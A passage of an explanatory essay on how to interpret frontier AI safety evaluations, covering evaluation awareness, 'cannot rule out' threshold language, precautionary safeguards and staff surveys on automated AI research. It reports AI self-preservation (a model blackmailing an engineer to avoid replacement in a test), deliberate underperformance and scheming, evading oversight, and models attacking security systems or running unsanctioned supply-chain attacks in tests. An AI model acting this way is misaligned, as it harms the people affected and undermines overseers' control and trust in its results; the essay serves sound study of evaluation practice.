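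Awareness of being tested could also affect ability tests, if a model deliberately did badly on them. Reviewers found no explicit case of this in the sample of 1,000 transcripts that Anthropic checked. Suppressing the model's awareness also did not significantly change its scores on two sets of biology questions. Anthropic then looked for tasks on which the model had got worse during training, and found eight among about 200. It had explanations for six. It thought the other two, both related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, were probably harmless variation, but acknowledged that its checks could easily miss subtle underperformance.

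Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. The newsletter onexerxes quotes research on Google's Gemini models in which the models sometimes took an artificial environment for a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. They then tended to use unconventional means or to play along. In those cases, a test would overstate how often the model misbehaves in real use. Whether a test overstates or understates misbehavior depends on what kind of test the model thinks it is.

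Evaluation awareness complicates the findings on Gemini 4 Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the model's safety approach on 13 October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance under a separate heading in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the company's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model might evade human oversight unless the developer adds protections. thezvi's commentary on the report describes Argon's evaluation awareness as much higher and finds evidence in both directions on whether it affects the results. Higher awareness is a good reason to trust the behavioural tests less, but it doesn't show whether Argon behaves better or worse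 than its scores suggest.

Developers could reduce this uncertainty by reporting, for each test, how the model behaved when it mentioned testing and when it didn't. They can also compare test results with real conversations, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6 with data from users who had opted in. Two methods gave conflicting results on whether Opus 4.6 misrepresented its finished work more or less often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic selected conversations that users had rated or that automatic filters had flagged, so the rates don't describe ordinary use as a whole.

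### The blackmail scenario

The best-known dispute over a propensity test began in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. In one test described in the system card, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails implying that the company would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The instructions told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair, even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values.

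Anthropic built the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Anthropic reported that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The company described such extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in earlier models.

The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". TechCrunch wrote that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". Both articles explained the fictional set-up further down, but someone who read only the headlines would expect blackmail whenever anyone tried to switch the model off. Anthropic's claim was much narrower. It had reported how often the model chose blackmail in a situation that left it one alternative to blackmail.

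The case for such tests is that they can reveal a possible failure before it harms anyone. A few weeks of testing with ordinary conversations might never show it, but a model with many millions of users will meet some very unusual situations. A single run that produces a blackmail threat is enough to show that the model can make one in some circumstances, and developers can then look for the cause and try to train the behaviour away.

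Critics can fairly reply that the 84% rate can't show how often blackmail would happen in practice. That depends on how often similar situations arise and whether the model would act the same way in them. If one conversation in ten million resembled the scenario and the 84% rate carried over, a billion conversations would include 84 blackmail attempts, but there would be none if no real conversation resembled it. Anthropic's test provides no way to choose between these figures.

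Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, also makes results harder to interpret. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a follow-up study from June 2025, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap suggests that a model that recognises a test could look much safer than it is.

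By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was choosing blackmail in almost no runs of the blackmail test, even when Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with testing. But when Anthropic used another tool to translate the model's internal activity into text, it found signs of evaluation awareness in a very high share of the test runs, though the model usually did not put this awareness into words. Suppression lowered that share, but not to near zero.

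The tool may overstate how often the model was aware, because the researchers sampled 50 points in each run and counted the model as aware if any one of them suggested it. If the tool gave a false alarm at 2% of points, independently, it would flag 64% of runs in which the model had no awareness. The near-zero blackmail rate could therefore reflect a real improvement, a model that recognises a contrived scenario, or some of each. Anyone who dismisses the 84% figure because the scenario was artificial should be equally reluctant to treat the later result as proof of safety in ordinary use.

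### The assumptions behind a safe result

To claim that a model is safe based on a test result, a developer has to assume several things that the test can't establish. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say that testers must have thought of the important ways a model could cause harm, and that the practice tasks must be good stand-ins for the real ones. For misuse, testers must also be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities.

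A developer that uses today's results to plan for future models must also assume that milder abilities exist that warn of dangerous ones, that they can be measured, and that they will appear early enough for it to act before the dangerous ones arrive. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a single advance, such as a better scaffold, could produce the milder and the dangerous abilities at the same time.

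In a companion paper, *Declare and Justify*, the same researchers argue that developers should state these assumptions openly and defend them as part of any argument that a model is safe. They think many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well. They propose that any regulation based on evaluations should require a developer to halt development if a test reveals danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions.

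Barnett and Thiergart's main claim is that evaluations can establish what a model can do, but never the limit of its abilities. This conflicts with Anthropic's approach to threshold tests. Anthropic holds that it can "confidently determine" that a model lacks a dangerous ability when the model falls short on a "rule-out" test. This reasoning works if the test is easier than the real task and the testers got close to the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart reply that there is no principled way to check how close the testers got.

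Barnett and Thiergart accept that the problem is less severe for misuse, because a tester doesn't need to find everything a model can do, only more than an attacker could find. Developers have some advantages over attackers, such as access to helpful-only versions and the ability to train a model on the dangerous task. These advantages last only while attackers can't steal the weights, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that company security could stop a determined state.

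A model acting on its own is harder to assess because it might use abilities that no tester had discovered. Testers can try to catch bad behaviour by setting up situations in which a model seems able to cause harm unnoticed. Barnett and Thiergart argue that these tests can reveal a bad propensity but can't provide robust evidence of a good one, because a capable model might recognise the set-up.

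Failed attempts to get a dangerous result from a model cannot establish a limit on its abilities, but if several skilled teams with good tools all fail, that is some evidence that ordinary attackers will fail too. Barnett and Thiergart allow for this by saying that a failure to find an ability isn't strong evidence "on its own". The remaining disagreement is about how much weight such failures deserve, and neither side has a method for calculating it.

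Some developers try to avoid questions of propensity by arguing that a model isn't able to cause the harm. Google DeepMind published such an argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals of its own. This kind of argument depends on ability tests, so poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance could undermine it. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and found new concerns that materially affected its scope. They warn that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken safety arguments that developers write themselves.

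## "Cannot rule out": what the phrase claims and what follows from it

Developers often write that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability when they can't show convincingly that their model lacks it. The phrase describes the developer's evidence, though it sounds like a statement about the model. Engineers testing Heron against its hacking threshold could report any of five things.

| Statement | What it describes | Could Heron be above the threshold? | Could Heron be below it? |
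|---|---|---|---|
| Heron is above the threshold | the model | yes | no |
| Heron is below the threshold | the model | no | yes |
| Nobody has shown that Heron is above | the evidence so far | yes | yes |
| Nobody can show that Heron is below | the evidence and the available tests | yes | yes |
| The result is inconclusive | one test | yes | yes |

If the threshold is clearly defined, Heron is either above it or below it, even if nobody knows which. But if Heron scores 57 against a warning line of 60, the engineers may have no proof that it is dangerous and no proof that it is safe.

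"Cannot rule out" means that nobody can show the model is below the threshold, not that the model is probably above it. A lack of proof that a model is dangerous isn't enough to justify the phrase. For example, nobody has shown that a pocket calculator can hack into a company, but we can still rule it out because it's easy to show that a calculator can't do this.

An inconclusive result concerns a single test. If the practice break-in test crashed halfway through, its result would be inconclusive, but a different test might still settle the question.

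The word "cannot" can cover quite different problems. The engineers may have run out of time, their tests may be too easy, or the written threshold may be too vague to test against. A few more weeks of work would probably help only if time was the problem.

### When a small chance is enough

It can make sense to put safeguards on a model that is probably safe. Suppose safeguards cost C, and prevent a loss of L if the model is dangerous. If the probability of danger is p, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of p × L. They are worth applying when this is more than they cost, which means when

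p > C/L

If the loss is 100 times the cost of the safeguards, C, the break-even probability is 1%. At a 5% chance of danger, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of 5C at a cost of C, so they are justified even though the model is 95% likely to be below the threshold.

The same rule gives a standard for ruling something out. With L = 100C, a developer should be more than 99% confident that a model is safe before going without safeguards. If L is 10,000C, as it might be for a pandemic, the threshold rises to 99.99%. Developers tend to use words such as "confidently" or "clearly" instead of a number, so readers can't tell which standard they applied.

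The rule leaves out a lot, including how to estimate p. Tests produce scores, and someone has to judge what a score implies about the chance of real harm.

The rule also assumes that safeguards work perfectly. If they prevent only half of the loss, the break-even probability doubles to 2%. At a 5% chance of danger, they would still be worth applying, but an expected loss of 2.5C would remain. That might be a reason to withhold the model, which the rule doesn't include as an option.

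Safeguards burden the developer and its legitimate users, while strangers would suffer most of the harm. A developer that counted only a tenth of that harm as its own would wait to add safeguards until the chance of danger reached 10%.

Finally, the developer could run more tests before deciding. If the chance of danger is 5%, a perfect test would show 19 times out of 20 that safeguards were unnecessary. That would cut the expected cost of safeguards from C to 0.05C, so the test would be worth up to 0.95C. But once a developer has built its filters, applying them to the next model may cost very little, and finding out whether that model needs them would then save little.

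### Two precautionary launches in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it explained that its policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), included filters on conversations about biological weapons and tighter security around the model's weights.

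*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says that the company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 required these protections, but "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Anthropic did rule this out for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model it released at the same time. It published the results for both models in one system card.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
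|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | up to 2.8× uplift acceptable; 5× or more a significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| First virology task | below 50% rules out; above 80% signals danger | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task | below 50% rules out; above 80% signals danger | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 4 was on the acceptable side of the line in the planning trial and well short of it on the knowledge questions. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it couldn't rule out the ASL-3 threshold because the trial result was too close to the line. Sonnet 4 was between the two lines on both virology tasks, where Anthropic said further evaluation was needed, and the company judged the model to be below the threshold. Both decisions were therefore judgements about all the evidence, including the views of outside biosecurity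 experts.

Anthropic had good reason not to rely on the 2.53 ratio. In the trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, plus or minus 13 points, and people who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points. In the extreme case where both averages were off by the full margin in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, a range that covers both of Anthropic's thresholds. On the other hand, every participant made at least one critical error.

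*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. A bigger trial would have narrowed the range around that estimate but would not have shown how many participants could carry out their plans. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a weak stand-in for real attacks. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant effect.

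Anthropic took the precaution partly because Opus 4 might be dangerous, but also because it wanted the protections in place before a model clearly needed them and expected to improve them through use. The C/L rule doesn't count either of these additional benefits. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, made a simpler case in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, which reported that Anthropic wasn't certain the model posed severe bioweapon risks but hadn't ruled them out.

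Two months later, OpenAI took a similar step with different wording. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a version of the chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a virtual computer. The company said it would treat the product as High in biology and chemistry, although it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm.

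Taken literally, this means only that nobody had shown the model to be above the threshold, which is also true of models far below it. OpenAI gives a more substantive argument later in the card. It reasoned that its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that a series of small improvements could carry a model across the threshold even if each one looked minor. If successive versions of Heron scored 51, 54, 57 and 60, none would seem much more dangerous than the one before, but the fourth would have reached the warning line.

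The test results were mixed. SecureBio gave the agent ten biology questions that required searching the scientific literature, and it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. The agent also failed on hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong. Seven outside experts thought it could shorten days of research to minutes, particularly for people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The High threshold concerns novices, so a benefit to trained people doesn't directly show whether the agent meets it.

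Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, said the company couldn't be sure that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI used almost the same sentence about definitive evidence when it released GPT-5 the following month.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities, which concern new weapons, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

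The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 varies in how strongly it states its claim about CB-1. The opening summary says that Anthropic judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities. The body says that it is difficult to be fully confident and that Anthropic has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them. After the test results, the card says that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. Someone who read only the summary would mistake a precaution for a finding. The safeguards are the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone using the card as evidence of what AI can do.

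Anthropic has become less confident in ruling out the higher threshold. In May 2025, it wrote that it could "confidently rule out" the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company's policy didn't publicly define ASL-4 at the time, although Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define each level before reaching the one below it. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic did say it was testing for substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes, but it called this work preliminary. Its claim to have ruled out ASL-4 couldn't be much more precise than its definition of ASL-4.

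By November 2025, Anthropic wrote that the equivalent judgement for Claude Opus 4.5 was less clear "than we would like". In a trial with experts, the model was meaningfully more helpful than earlier ones, though the resulting protocols still contained errors that made them unworkable. Anthropic also said it had a limited understanding of what state weapons programmes lack, partly because it couldn't access the relevant information. Better tests of the model wouldn't remove that uncertainty. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold.

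In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 and CB-2, which it held "with some uncertainty". The wording of the threshold had changed in between, so the statements don't express confidence in exactly the same claim, but they do show that Anthropic found it harder to rule out the more serious danger as its models improved.

The evidence on Mythos 5.1 is mixed. On an RNA sequence design task, the model did better on average than at least three quarters of the 57 people who had attempted the task. In a planning exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, biologists worked with experts in using language models. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease, and those teams scored only slightly higher than the others. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', which suggests that the model made up for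 much of the missing expertise. But the specialists weren't necessarily world-leading experts, and the exercise didn't test laboratory work.

Anthropic's case that the model falls short of CB-2 depends mainly on weaknesses that experts found when they used it. The model rarely had original ideas, tended to follow the user's framing even when it was poor, and gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses. On a scale where 4 means the insight of a world-leading expert, biologists gave it a median of 2 for uplift. Of three chemists, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

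These experts mostly used an earlier helpful-only version of the model, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses are somewhat worse in that version. If so, the released model may be closer to CB-2 than the ratings suggest. Anthropic says it saw similar weaknesses in the released model, but that the difference between the versions modestly lowers its confidence.

Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos 5.1 crossed the CB-1 threshold, so it treated the model as if it had. It judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold, but still gave it wider restrictions on biology than it had given weaker models such as Claude Opus 5. The CB-2 decision fits a wider change in Anthropic's policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of the policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall risk. This approach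 lets a developer match its safeguards to its level of doubt, but makes it harder for outsiders to predict which safeguards will follow from a given result.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

For GPT-6 Astra, a "cannot rule out" judgment became a positive finding in less than a month. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. A model reaches Critical, the level above High, if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

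On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that preliminary results were strong enough that the company couldn't rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. It paused some work on Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning for risky actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted the phrase accurately in its first sentence, but its headline mentioned only the capabilities.

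Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. This is slightly stronger than "cannot rule out", because a company may be unable to rule out an ability simply because it hasn't tested for it, while preliminary evidence gives some reason to think the model has the ability.

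On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold, and described the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

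This is much better evidence than a high score on an old test, and it directly concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI still had to use some judgement to reach its conclusion, since the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples involve only a few.

Many of the precautions came before the finding, which can be sensible under the C/L rule. If a 1% chance of danger justifies basic safeguards, learning that the chance is 95% rather than 30% doesn't affect whether to have them, though it can affect how strong they need to be and whether to release the model at all.

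OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited the model to defensive work, such as reviewing code for security problems, and blocked it from creating exploits. It planned to offer more advanced features to a small group of testers first. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's own refusals, and OpenAI relied on separate filters and account monitoring to catch such requests.

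On 28 September, outside testers at AISI (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services the target relies on. This finding concerns Astra's propensity to act this way, whereas the Critical threshold concerns ability.

OpenAI had tested for unauthorised behaviour too. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The two results come from different situations, so they don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's zero doesn't show that Astra stays within its permissions in general. Knowing only that OpenAI had classified the model as Critical and added safeguards would also have told a reader little about this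 risk.

### An inconclusive score

The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the threshold range for harmful manipulation on the influence-campaign test, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people and appeared saturated.

Both are good reasons not to conclude that the model is above the threshold, but they give no reason to think it is below. Based on this test alone, Anthropic could just as accurately have written that it couldn't rule out the model being above the threshold.

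The wording matters because it affects what readers expect the developer to do next. After Opus 4 and Astra, "cannot rule out" suggests that a developer will add safeguards until it knows more, while "inconclusive" suggests only that the test needs improving. Anthropic might still have been right not to treat the model as above the threshold, for example if other evidence suggested that it was well below, or if the possible harm was small compared with the burden of safeguards. Giving such a reason would have been more useful than the label alone.

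### Prudence, or a way of not finding out

Supporters consider precautionary classification a sensible response to doubt. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk". The case is strongest for biological weapons, because definitive evidence could come only after an attack.

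Some of the press treated the same classification as a warning. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) has a headline that most people would read as saying the model was dangerous, though the article's first sentence said only that it "might" raise the risk. The headline isn't exactly wrong, because if the chance that a model could help a novice rises from 1% to 5%, the risk has gone up, even though the model probably can't help one. But OpenAI hadn't published a probability, so readers couldn't tell a small but serious chance from a likely danger.

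A reader told that there is no "definitive evidence" could just as easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the safeguards are for show, when even a 5% chance that the model is above the threshold could justify them. A developer could prevent both mistakes by giving a rough probability, or at least by saying whether it thinks the model is more likely above or below the threshold.

Critics also argue that the phrase lets developers avoid finding out whether the danger is real. After the release of Opus 4, Ho and Berg asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* how Anthropic had concluded that it couldn't rule out the danger. Research that might settle such questions was scarce. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have run a trial of whether its model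 helped people plan a biological attack. OpenAI, which classified ChatGPT agent as High that year, had not run one.

Developers can reply that these trials are slow and often inconclusive. The eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, left its main question open. Anthropic pointed out in its ASL-3 report that determining a model's status takes longer as models near a threshold. Applying safeguards in the meantime protects the public better than releasing the model without them, and probably does more good than withholding it for a test that may not give an answer.

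That argument strongly supports acting before the answer is known, but gives less support for leaving the question open indefinitely. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it said it would continue testing and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold, but it set no date for deciding. Sixteen months later, it still expressed doubt about whether a model had passed the threshold for known weapons.

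Leaving the question open may do the developer little harm, since its filters are already running. An answer matters more to governments, which have to decide how much to spend on defences against biological attack, and to companies that release models without such filters, which need to know whether they are taking a serious risk.

The precaution's value also depends on whether the safeguards are real. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of OpenAI's launch, says it would be nice to know whether OpenAI claimed to have its High-level security controls in place, and calls such a claim "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". If outsiders can check neither the model's level nor the protections, they have to trust the developer on both.

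## Expert judgement in place of a test: the case of automated AI research

Once models saturate a test, a developer needs another basis for saying that a model is below a threshold. It could write harder tasks, but Anthropic has suggested that a representative set of AI research tasks might cost more and work less well than measuring how its models affect research inside the company. Developers therefore compare each model with earlier ones, ask experts, often their own staff, for their views, and make an overall judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is a good example because the company has published who it asked, roughly what it asked them and how they answered.

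This threshold exists because models could speed up AI progress so much that developers' methods for assessing and reducing risk fall behind. Anthropic also treats skill at AI research as an early warning that models could do other kinds of research, or act on their own, at a high level.

### Three wordings of the threshold

In its cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic used two thresholds for research. A model reaches the first, AI R&D-4, if it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reaches the second, AI R&D-5, if it can cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in the computing power used to train leading models, counting better methods as extra computing power. The Responsible Scaling Policy then in force set the AI R&D-5 threshold at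 one year of growth equal to two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

The third wording appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in February under a new version of the policy. It concerns models that could either take over all the work of large teams of leading researchers or "dramatically accelerate" it, in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

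Replacing a junior researcher is easier than replacing a whole team of leading ones, so a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't fully automate the team. This gives Anthropic some margin for error when it uses junior researchers as the comparison. But a model could dramatically accelerate a team without replacing anyone on it, for example by letting each of 200 researchers run five times as many experiments. Evidence that a model can't do a junior researcher's whole job has little bearing on whether it could accelerate a team in this way.

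### The two staff surveys

By November 2025, Anthropic's automated tests could no longer rule out the AI R&D-4 threshold on their own. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on a set of research tasks where a score below 0.60 would have ruled it out. Opus 4.6 later passed most of the tests for this threshold but failed one for a lower level of ability, solving an average of 21.24 of 45 hard programming problems when the pass mark was 22.5. This suggests that the pass marks for the higher level were not reliably harder to reach than those for the lower one.

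Anthropic based its conclusion about Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of technical staff. A similar survey was part of its case for Opus 4.5, though the two surveys differed in several ways.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | 16, from a deliberately wider range of roles |
| Main question | Could the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Was it more than 50% likely that three months of better tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? |
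| Rule for ruling out | Under half say yes, and the median productivity boost is below 3× | None set in advance |
| Reported result | 0 of 18 said yes | 0 of 16 said yes, after follow-up |
| Median productivity gain | 100% | 100% |
| Mean productivity gain | 220% | 152% |

For the first survey, participants spent more than two hours testing Opus 4.5 on their own research work, taking notes and keeping transcripts. Two described it as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats, but none thought it had crossed the threshold. Users found that it did well on clearly specified tasks but lacked a human employee's grasp of the overall goal.

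Anthropic widened the group for Opus 4.6 because heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people who rarely use a model may not know what it can do. The change also makes the two results hard to compare. If the second group rated the model as less capable than the first group would have, the survey could fail to show an improvement.

In the first answers on Opus 4.6, eleven people thought replacement was unlikely within three months, three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic individually contacted the five who thought it was likely or already possible. Several of them had given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the card, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic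 about the model on reflection.

Checking inconsistent answers was reasonable. But Anthropic describes no follow-up with the other eleven, some of whom might have misread the question in the opposite direction or become more optimistic about the model on reflection. Following up only with people who said yes can only reduce the number of yes answers. Anthropic could have avoided this by following up with everyone, or with a random sample of both groups.

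### Why a majority is the wrong standard

Under the rule for Opus 4.5, Anthropic could have ruled out the threshold even if eight of the 18 participants had said that the model could completely automate a junior researcher. If even a quarter of them had said so, that would have been strong evidence of a substantial chance that the model had crossed the threshold, because most of them used Claude Code heavily and had just spent hours testing the model on their own work.

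A majority vote is a reasonable way to find out which of two answers experts think is more likely. Ruling out a danger requires much more confidence, over 99% if the possible loss is 100 times the cost of safeguards. For Opus 4.6, 31% of respondents initially said yes, and on those answers the model would still have met both parts of the earlier rule.

The wording of the second survey adds another majority requirement, because respondents counted as a yes only if they thought replacement was more than 50% likely. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have recorded zero yeses, the same result as if they had all put it at 1%.

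The productivity half of the rule also depends on how Anthropic summarised the answers. The median gain for Opus 4.5 was 100%, or 2×, which is below the limit of 3×, but the mean gain was 220%, or 3.2×, which is above it. The median is a sensible choice if the highest estimates are mistakes. But if they come from people whose work the model is unusually good at, they are the estimates most worth investigating.

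### Sixteen opinions are not sixteen trials

When none of 16 surveyed staff says yes, the result at best bounds the share of similar staff who would say yes. If the responses are treated as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on that share is about 17%. This isn't a bound on the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, because the respondents are not independent tests of the model.

The respondents also share many possible sources of error. They use the same model with similar tools, work for the same employer, and may all be equally poor at predicting what three months of improvements would do. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, and their errors are about equally large, the average of n opinions is only as precise as the average of

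n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 16 people and a correlation of 0.2, that is four independent opinions. For a correlation of 0.5, it is fewer than two, and surveying the entire company would never bring it above two.

Correlated errors matter most when everyone agrees. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is above the threshold and that, if it is, each of the 16 respondents independently has an even chance of noticing. The probability that all 16 would miss it is one in 65,536, so a unanimous no would practically settle the question. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the respondents share a blind spot, such as a way of using the model that nobody at the company has tried, which would lead them all to answer no even if the model were above the threshold. If they would also all answer no when the model is below the threshold, a unanimous no reduces the chance that it is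 above from 20% to 2.4%. That would still fail the 99% standard, and asking more colleagues with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

Anthropic had evidence that such a blind spot was possible. An experimental scaffold had more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result at speeding up low-level code, and some respondents felt the model could already do an entry-level researcher's job with sufficiently powerful tools. Anthropic described the model as in a "gray zone" where its distance from the threshold was unclear. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was below AI R&D-4, but said the case for this was weaker than for any previous model.

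The judgement made little immediate difference to the safeguards. For a model at AI R&D-4, the policy required a written report arguing that risks from misaligned goals were acceptably low, and security that Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic had promised after Opus 4.5 to write such reports for more capable models, to avoid relying on close calls about the threshold. The survey mattered much more when Anthropic used it in the February Risk Report as evidence that the risk itself was very low.

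### METR's review

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it concluded that the evidence in the Risk Report was inadequate to establish this, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only that evidence to go on.

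METR considered the survey's sample of 16 a minor weakness and its answer options a significant one. The lowest option for the replacement question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the answers could not distinguish a negligible risk from one just under 50%. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's framing may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic had titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated both the framing and the selective follow-ups as minor issues. It had seen only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had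 put strong pressure on anyone.

Based on its own trials of programmers' productivity, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It doubted even more that they could judge the best performance obtainable from a model they had hardly used. These errors make the survey weaker evidence in either direction. They don't necessarily make a model look safer than it is, since people may also overestimate how much it helps them.

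One objection concerned a counting error. Anthropic wrote in the Risk Report that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but one of the five people it contacted never directly answered that the model was below it. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but Anthropic still counted a missing answer as a no. METR suggested reporting that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and that one did not answer directly.

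METR's other significant objections were to the argument built on the survey. Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but needed an explicit argument. METR also pointed out that AI could dramatically speed up progress without automating research completely. Models might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to full automation, but was therefore uncertain whether this was enough to consider the risk low.

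After receiving the draft objections, Anthropic planned changes to the Risk Report, and METR wrote a second version of its review assuming the company would make them. METR expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and to specify that the survey asked only about "modest" improvements to the model's tools. The second change matters because someone can doubt that modest improvements would be enough and still think that major ones would be. With these corrections, METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence. It still had significant objections to the reasoning, because the corrections didn't change the questions Anthropic had asked its staff.

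### Measuring acceleration directly

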